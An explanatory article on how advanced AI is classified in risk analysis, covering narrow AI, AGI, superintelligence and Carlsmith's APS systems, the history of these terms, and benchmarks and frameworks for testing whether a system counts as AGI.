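# Narrow AI, AGI and APS systems: how advanced AI is classified in risk analysis

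## What do narrow AI, AGI and APS mean, and where did the terms come from?

Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and APS systems are categories of AI based on what a system can do. Narrow AI performs one task or a few related tasks. AGI has roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. An APS system has advanced capabilities, makes plans to achieve objectives, and can account for the effects of gaining power when it plans. The first two terms came from AI researchers and futurists, and the third comes from a 2021 report on whether AI could permanently disempower humanity. The choice of category matters because it determines which systems a forecast, law or safety test covers.

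### Basic vocabulary

A *model* is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *system* is the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. A *task* is a piece of work with some standard of success, like translating a letter or winning a game of chess. A *capability* is the ability to do a task or kind of task to a given standard. It differs from *propensity*, which is what a system tends to do in practice.

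In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith loosely defines an *agent* as something that pursues objectives, guided by a model of the world. "Model" here means a picture of how actions lead to results, not a trained network. For example, a traveller is behaving as an agent when they want to be in New York and so buy a flight, check when it leaves and get up early to pack.

Confusing a model with a system can lead to large errors about capability. The research organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. The same network scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests, according to the AGI Society's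 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, argue for testing whole systems rather than models alone. Developers often don't disclose how their products work internally, the parts may not be separable, and a score for the model alone reveals little about the product in use. They concede that this approach has an odd result, because the same model counts as more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by using a calculator. Web search also turns a test of memory for historical events into a test of searching.

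People can also credit an achievement to the wrong system. Within days of the first public statements that Astra was AGI, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it.

With these words in hand, the main categories are short to state.

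*Narrow AI*, or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is an example.

*AGI* is AI with roughly human breadth of cognitive ability. Definitions differ on how well the system must perform, which tasks count and whether it must be able to learn new ones, so people disagree about which systems qualify. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that was his personal view too. The AGI Society observed that neither named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained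 them to do, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article.

*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, ranks it as by far the highest bar among the common terms for advanced AI. By general agreement, no system meets it.

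*APS system* is Carlsmith's term for an advanced, planning, strategically aware system. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using models of the world that are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. People disagree about whether this is still true of the agents of 2026.

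### How the words arose

Superintelligence is the oldest of these ideas. In 1964 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a passage that jefftk revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026). Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

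The contrast between strong and weak AI dates from 1980 and originally concerned minds, not breadth of ability. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer program could have a mind in exactly the sense that humans have minds. Weak AI, as philosophers now usually put it, claims only that machines could act as if they were intelligent. In this sense, a chess program with a mind would confirm strong AI, but a machine that did every human job without understanding anything would not. The phrase soon took on other meanings. AISafety.info notes that people also use "strong AI" roughly as a synonym for AGI, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil paired it with "narrow AI", which made the contrast about range of abilities instead of minds.

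The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper warned about arms races, arguing that fully automated arms production would destabilise a confrontation between rough equals because each side would feel pressure to start building first. Gubrud defined the term as covering systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" (quoted by Burnell and colleagues), can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

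AI researchers got the term separately. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. "Strong AI" was unattractive because Searle had already given it a meaning, and because its opposite, "weak AI", sounded like an insult to the builders of programs such as Deep Blue. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates the book to 2005.

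The definition in that book differs from Gubrud's. It required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. It set no human benchmark, whereas Gubrud's definition did, without requiring self-understanding or autonomy. A machine that matched human reasoning but did nothing without instructions might therefore meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's. People who argue today about whether AGI has arrived often choose between the requirements in these two founding texts without saying so.

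Goertzel had reservations about all three words in "artificial general intelligence", including "general", because no real intelligence will ever be totally general. For years the term was used mainly by a small group of researchers at odds with the rest of their field. Its meaning changed after companies adopted it. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean either superintelligence or something with a soul or consciousness. The second usage raises a question close to Searle's.

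Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, coined "APS" in a 2021 report. He observed that people were using "AGI" to mean human-level ability, a human-like capacity to learn, a particular method of building systems, or sometimes just "the big AI thing". He needed a term for systems whose efforts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he based it on the properties his argument used.

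### Breadth, level and goal-directed planning

Policy papers often arrange the terms as successive stages. In Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, governments already have strategies for narrow AI, AGI comes next, and the initial conditions of AGI determine whether the superintelligence that follows will benefit humanity. That may turn out to be a fair forecast of the order in which things happen. As a classification it misleads, because the words measure different things. "Narrow" and "general" describe breadth. Superintelligence sets a level of performance, and APS describes a combination of capability and goal-directed cognition. Familiar machines land in quite different places on these scales:

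| System | Breadth | Level | Better than the best humans at tasks that confer power | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above human | No | No | No |
| Chess engine such as AlphaZero | A few board games | Above human | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | Very wide | Uneven, and varies by model | Depends on the model | Unclear from its text alone | Unclear from its text alone |

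The breadth of a system's abilities is separate from their level. Musser writes that calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Early proponents of the term AGI knew this, and Goertzel presented a formal definition at a 2010 conference that separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

A system can plan without having strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and AlphaGo as agentic planners because they use a model of the game to choose moves that lead towards a win. But AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as planning only if it chooses its outputs to promote its own objectives.

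Even the "No" for the calculator depends on the date, because Carlsmith allows that the tasks which give power change with technology and society. Fast arithmetic gives little power now that everyone has it. In 1940, armies employed rooms of people to compute artillery tables, so a pocket calculator would have been a closer case.

Superintelligence does rank above AGI in generality, since Bostrom's definition requires breadth and anything that met it would have at least human generality. APS has no fixed place in that ranking. A system that beat every human at hacking and persuasion, and planned with an accurate understanding of what gaining power would achieve, would qualify as APS even if it failed at most of what people do. Carlsmith says that the capability condition does not require AGI. Generality without a single planning agent is also conceivable. The researcher Eric Drexler proposed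 "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of separate AI products that together reach superhuman performance on nearly everything, with agents as only one product among many.

### Four kinds of definition

The terms above are a small sample. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and considers what each definition is for rather than which one is correct. People building AI need to know what they are aiming at and which techniques belong to the field. Researchers studying its effects on society need terms that connect the technology to its consequences, and regulators need a boundary that a court or an agency can apply.

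A law can fail if its definitions draw a boundary in the wrong place. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. American export controls in the 1990s set a threshold for "high-performance computers" that officials had to revise six times within a decade as ordinary computers exceeded it. Courts in many jurisdictions also read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, so a law about "advanced AI" might not cover what experts had in mind.

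The Institute for Law & AI sorts the definitions into four kinds:

| Kind of definition | What it picks out | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| By form | What the system is like: mind-like, autonomous, general, human-level | Strong AI, most definitions of AGI, superintelligence, general-purpose AI |
| By development path | How developers might build it | AGI from scaling up existing methods, simulation of whole brains |
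| By social change | What it does to the economy and society | Transformative AI, AGI in OpenAI's economic sense |
| By dangerous or critical capability | What it can do that would mark a turning point | APS systems, high-level machine intelligence |

Narrow AI has no entry, because the review covers only advanced systems. By the same logic it would count as a definition by form.

Definitions of AGI fall under two headings, form and social change. Nearly twenty of the collected definitions describe its form, ranging from systems that handle a broad range of tasks satisfactorily to systems that can do almost everything a human can. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is listed under social change because it refers to the economy. The four kinds of definition are not strictly separate. One definition listed under form describes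 AGI as an agent whose world model is far more accurate than a human's in "domains that matter for competition over resources", which is much closer to APS than to the other AGI definitions on that list.

Each approach has a weakness. Definitions by form are familiar but ambiguous, and testers struggle to measure properties such as generality or autonomy. Definitions by development path may become outdated when developers turn to other methods. Social change may be visible only after a technology has spread through the economy, which is late for a regulator. The Institute for Law & AI considers definitions by dangerous capability perhaps the most promising for regulation, because they describe what people want to prevent. However, nobody can list every dangerous capability before it appears.

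## Where does narrow AI end and general AI begin?

Separating narrow AI from general AI requires measuring breadth, which can mean either the range of tasks a system can do now or the range it could learn to do. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between narrow AI and AGI too easily conflates the two. He makes the point in passing and gives no examples, but systems that are broad in one sense and narrow in the other are easy to find.

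### Learning tasks and performing them

MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. Its learning procedure is fairly broad, since it works for chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games, but each training run produces a narrow network that plays only the game it was trained on.

A system can also perform a wide range of tasks without any learning. Suppose a company hired programmers to write a separate program for every office task and put all the programs behind one menu. The resulting system would do more tasks than any employee, but it couldn't handle a new kind of form until the programmers wrote more code.

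The distinction between having a skill and being able to learn one rarely matters when we talk about people, because they usually have both abilities. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been good at learning it. This inference fails for machines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine changing the rules of chess. Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

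How much learning counts also depends on how long the agents are tested. Legg and Hutter compare two agents that earn a reward on each turn. One quickly learns to earn 0.9 every turn. The other explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. A child is like the explorer, since it cannot do most jobs today but could learn nearly any of them given years.

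Some definitions of AGI are based on the tasks a system can perform, and others on the tasks it can learn. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) examines nine proposals. Legg's describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan instead requires AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) combines the two, defining general intelligence as the capacity to "acquire and deploy competencies across any domain of tasks", given enough time and information. Because this definition doesn't limit the time allowed, a system that needed ten thousand years of practice to learn to drive could still qualify.

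### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single line between narrow AI and AGI with a grid. The rows show performance (how well a system does a task compared with people), and the columns show generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). The examples in the grid date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues describe their placement as approximate.

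| Level | Standard | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
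| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is ASI |

A system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few. From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its written English, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent people.

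Some of the placements look odd. Calculator software beats everyone at arithmetic but sits at level 0, because Morris and colleagues don't count it as AI. Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, counts as general because people do the work. DALL-E 2, an image generator, rates as Expert because most people draw worse, even though it often gave hands the wrong number of fingers. The paper's rule would instead compare it with people who can draw.

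The grid includes learning among its tasks. Morris and colleagues argue that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use, so a general system has to be able to learn new skills and recognise when it needs help. They call these abilities key prerequisites for generality, but leave open whether a system must pass the learning tasks to count as general, and what share of all tasks it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since we call people generally intelligent even though individuals are also inconsistent. A system that did 95% of the tasks but couldn't learn anything new would therefore be hard to classify.

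The choice of people to compare a system with matters as much as the choice of tasks. The 2026 follow-up by Burnell and colleagues includes learning as one of ten cognitive faculties. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The median member of that sample may never have programmed, so beating them at programming is far easier than beating the median programmer, as the Competent level required in 2023.

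Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because it depends on how people choose to use a system as well as on what the system can do. At level 0, a human does everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant that acts only when asked, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a human gives feedback, and an agent that works alone. More capable systems make higher levels practical, but people can still choose lower ones, as a hospital might by keeping a highly capable diagnostic system as a consultant. A narrow system can also have a lot of autonomy. Morris and colleagues would classify a car that drives itself everywhere as narrow AI at the Virtuoso or Superhuman level of performance.

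### Breadth by degrees

The grid has only two columns, but in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees. Their objection is mild, since they call the earlier scheme a valuable starting point, and that scheme already defined generality as a range that can be wider or narrower. But forecasting an agent's effects requires knowing how general it is, so they propose five grades, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything in any domain.

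| Grade | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, with no transfer even to close relatives of it | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work across domains that draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Work across most domains of human cognitive tasks | None given |
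| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task | None given |

They also grade autonomy separately, and the two scales come apart in their examples. Waymo's car has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 and less generality.

The line between narrow and general AI could go in several places on the five-grade scale. Someone who takes "general" to mean "no longer confined to one kind of task" would put it between G.2 and G.3, while someone who requires human breadth would start general AI at G.4 or G.5. Lawmakers face a similar choice when they regulate models with "significant generality", as the European Union does.

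The grades also depend on how one divides up tasks. A driver steers, plans routes, predicts what pedestrians will do and obeys traffic law. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat these as one bundle of related tasks, but a different division could make the same self-driving car look more general. Words like "master" also make the grades depend on performance, though the scale is supposed to measure breadth. For example, one has to decide how well an agent must translate before translation counts as one of its domains.

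### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid drawing up a list of tasks at all. They surveyed definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula that covers every environment a computer could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

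The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far, including a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing.
- E is the set of all environments whose workings a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Chance is allowed, as long as a computer could calculate the odds.
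- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves.
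- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Their example is an intelligence-test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler. An agent that reasons this way will tend to do well in simple environments, so the formula gives them the most weight.

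To see how the sum works, imagine that only three environments exist. In the first, one of two levers always gives a reward. In the second, which Legg and Hutter also use, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess machine's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
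| Two levers | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternating actions | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.001 | 0.1125 |

The chess machine is perfect at the hardest task, but this adds very little to its score. The learner, which is mediocre at two trivial games, scores about 115 times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that the real Deep Blue would score below a very basic program that records which actions have earned rewards after which observations, because Deep Blue can't exploit even an obvious pattern outside chess.

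Nobody can calculate the exact sum, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that generates each environment. The natural way to find K is to run all the shorter programs and see what they produce, but some never stop, and no general procedure can identify every program that will run forever. Legg and Hutter suggest an approximation in which a tester would generate environments at random, try the agent in each one and weight the results by program length.

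The other difficulty is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If we swap our computer for one with the rules of chess built in, chess might take only 2 bits to describe, while the levers take 8 and the alternating game takes 10. The chess machine then scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.0035, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

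Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem, and in 2007 they had no elegant solution to it. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines alters K by a limited number of bits. But each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight, and the limit can be large for a contrived machine. They recommend choosing a simple reference machine and expect the choice to matter little for very capable agents.

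Other researchers reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disputes the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Without that justification, it is unclear why simple environments should dominate the score. The tasks that matter to people, such as raising a child or running a hospital, probably don't have short descriptions.

Legg and Hutter's formula ranks systems but sets no threshold between narrow and general AI, and it doesn't show where humans would rank. They note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from our own senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

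### Efficiency of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to define general intelligence without reference to humans. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, yet the human body is useless on Venus or in the open ocean. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People easily find short routes between a few points on a map but do very badly when asked for the longest route. Chollet therefore ties generality to a chosen range of tasks, and argues that the human range is the only one we can currently assess meaningfully.

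Chollet argues mainly against treating skill as evidence of intelligence. Developers can increase a program's skill at a known task without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He imagines a program that is little more than a huge table. For each situation, it looks up the most similar one it has stored and repeats the action that worked. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game without becoming better prepared for a new one.

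His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He separates the "intelligent system", which does the learning, from the "skill program" it produces. A procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent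 system in this sense, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program.

On this view, narrow and general AI lie on a spectrum of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility doesn't generalise at all. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. Humans go further and handle entirely new kinds of task. In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached broad generalisation.

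Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions how much it covers. One speaker doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The definition also has a more practical limitation for risk analysis, because a system that needed 45,000 years of practice to become good at hacking can do as much harm as an equally skilled system that learned quickly. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal.

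### Were language models general from the start?

These distinctions help in assessing the 2023 argument by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that models such as GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 and Claude were already AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and these models had enough of it. They could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and handle images as well as text. They could also take on a task from a plain instruction or a few examples in the prompt.

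Few people dispute the list of abilities. The disagreement is over whether generality is enough, and Morris and colleagues reply that it must come with performance. If a model can write code or do mathematics but is often wrong, they don't think its generality is worth much yet. This reply gets weaker as models improve. It also needs a standard of reliability, and because people are inconsistent, it is hard to set one that some of them wouldn't fail.

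Another objection, which applies whatever a model's error rate, is that language models do not learn continually. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, an AGI must be able to learn to solve new problems. A language model adapts to examples in its prompt, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count as learning, but the trained network does not change, so the next conversation starts from the same point. Developers can partly get around this by adding a memory that stores notes between conversations, so the objection is stronger against a model alone than against a system that includes such a memory.

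Chollet's definition leads to a further objection, about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If more data can produce more skills, a model's wide range of skills may only reflect how much data its developers used.

A defender could answer that people don't start from nothing either, because they inherit much from evolution, and that training on text is the machine's equivalent. In his paper, Chollet argues that evolution passes information into genes very slowly, so people can't be born with much specifically human knowledge. He thinks what they are born with is probably small, consisting of a basic sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. Most of what an adult knows comes from one lifetime of experience, and a language model gets far more experience than that.

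The efficiency objection bears strongly on how intelligent the models were, but it doesn't make them narrow. By 2023 one network could write a poem, fix a program and explain a contract, and these are too varied to count as a small family of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that language models were no longer narrow. Whether they were AGI depends on what else the term requires, and people continued to disagree about that as the models improved, up to the announcements of September 2026.

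### One chatbot under each criterion

ChatGPT was already AGI in 2023 if breadth alone makes a system general, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued. Morris and colleagues classified it as Emerging AGI, the lowest general level. In September 2023, they rated it Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy.

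Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the GPT-3.5 version at G.3 because it could retrieve information, give advice and translate. They gave the same grade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and more capable model that could also operate a computer. They rated it higher on their scales for autonomy, effect on the world and goal complexity.

ChatGPT has no known score on Legg and Hutter's measure. A tester could estimate its score by describing thousands of randomly generated games to it in text and adding up its weighted rewards. The estimate would still depend on the choice of reference machine, and there would be no pass mark to compare it with.

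Chollet's definition is the hardest to apply, because it isn't obvious what to test. ChatGPT's trained network resembles a skill program, the product of a learning process that used an enormous amount of data. But within a conversation, ChatGPT could learn a made-up word or a new card game from a few lines of explanation, which looks like efficient learning on a small scale. A fair test would have to use tasks new to both the model and its developers, and count the training data as experience.

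## How can AGI be tested, and have any systems passed?

Testing a system against a definition of AGI requires choosing the tasks, the people to compare the system with and the score that counts as a pass. Researchers have taken tasks from intelligence tests, laboratory studies of human thinking and paid work. Different choices lead to different verdicts on the same systems.

### Adapting human intelligence tests

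*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. It takes its tasks from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one memory task, for instance, tend to do well on similar ones, so the theory groups those tasks into one broad ability.

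Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, excluding physical skills. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, so that a system can't get a high score by excelling at only a few. A score of 100% means AGI. The standard is what one educated adult can do, so a system doesn't need the combined expertise of every profession.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
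|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in arithmetic, geometry or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
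| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a draft novel seen yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing long-term memories. It failed memory tasks that people do without effort, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). In one sample question, the model is asked for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign and should answer that there was no such campaign.

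Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can score a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore can't train a model on the exact questions, but two testers might reach different scores.

A total can also hide a severe weakness, as two invented systems show:

| System | Each of the nine other abilities | Long-term memory storage | Total |
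|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 0% | 81% |
| B | 8.1% | 8.1% | 81% |

System A could draft a contract one day and not remember the client the next. System B is slightly worse at everything else, but it could learn and remember an employer's procedures. If testers instead used a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten results multiplied together, A would score 0% and B would still score 81%.

The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 44%. A perfect score requires full marks in every ability, whatever the weights. But a score of 57% doesn't mean that developers are 57% of the way to AGI, because the remaining marks may be much harder or much easier to gain than the earlier ones.

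Tests designed for people also leave out some abilities that people can be assumed to have. Almost anyone who can do calculus can remember what happened yesterday, so an examiner has little reason to test for it. GPT-5 could do calculus but had no such memory. A tester would have to decide whether notes saved by the software around a model count as memory.

### Comparing a system with a sample of people

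The March 2026 Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. The eight basic faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

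Neither mathematics nor speed is a separate faculty on this list. Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed, but they point out that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also leave out creativity because judgements of quality are too subjective, though they would test abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

Their evaluation has three stages. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and then work out what percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty. The adults must have the same instructions and tools as the system, including web search if the system can use it.

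Burnell and colleagues also set conditions for the tasks. Each should isolate one ability, so that testers can trace a failure to its cause. The questions should be private, since a model trained on the answers may only be repeating them. An independent party should check the questions and the results. Testers should vary the format and include tasks that people find easy as well as tasks they find hard. They should report how uncertain each score is, because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

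Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns that a system's profile of results could show. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match nearly anyone in the sample at everything tested, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks.

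The middle standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them, because each extra faculty would halve the number who remained. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but it cannot exceed half. Most people would therefore show the first pattern, with a weakness somewhere, and a system could fail this test of AGI while being more evenly capable than some of them.

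Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They have yet to reach a verdict with their own framework, and their paper profiles only hypothetical systems. They also found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle have offered $200,000 for tests of five poorly covered faculties, according to 吴, in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AGI claims. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how much a weakness in one faculty would harm a system's work.

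### Measuring paid work

OpenAI's charter avoids that uncertainty by defining AGI in terms of work, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system can meet this definition regardless of how it thinks.

The word "most" is hard to apply because it depends on how work is measured. If desk jobs took up 40% of working hours and earned 60% of wages, a system that beat people at every desk job but could do no physical work would count as AGI by wages but not by hours.

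The phrase "economically valuable" is also a problem. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so the definition favours economic productivity over care and ethical judgement (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). The standard can also change as machines improve, as it did with arithmetic.

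Nobody has tested a system on most of the economy's work, but two tests cover parts of it. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

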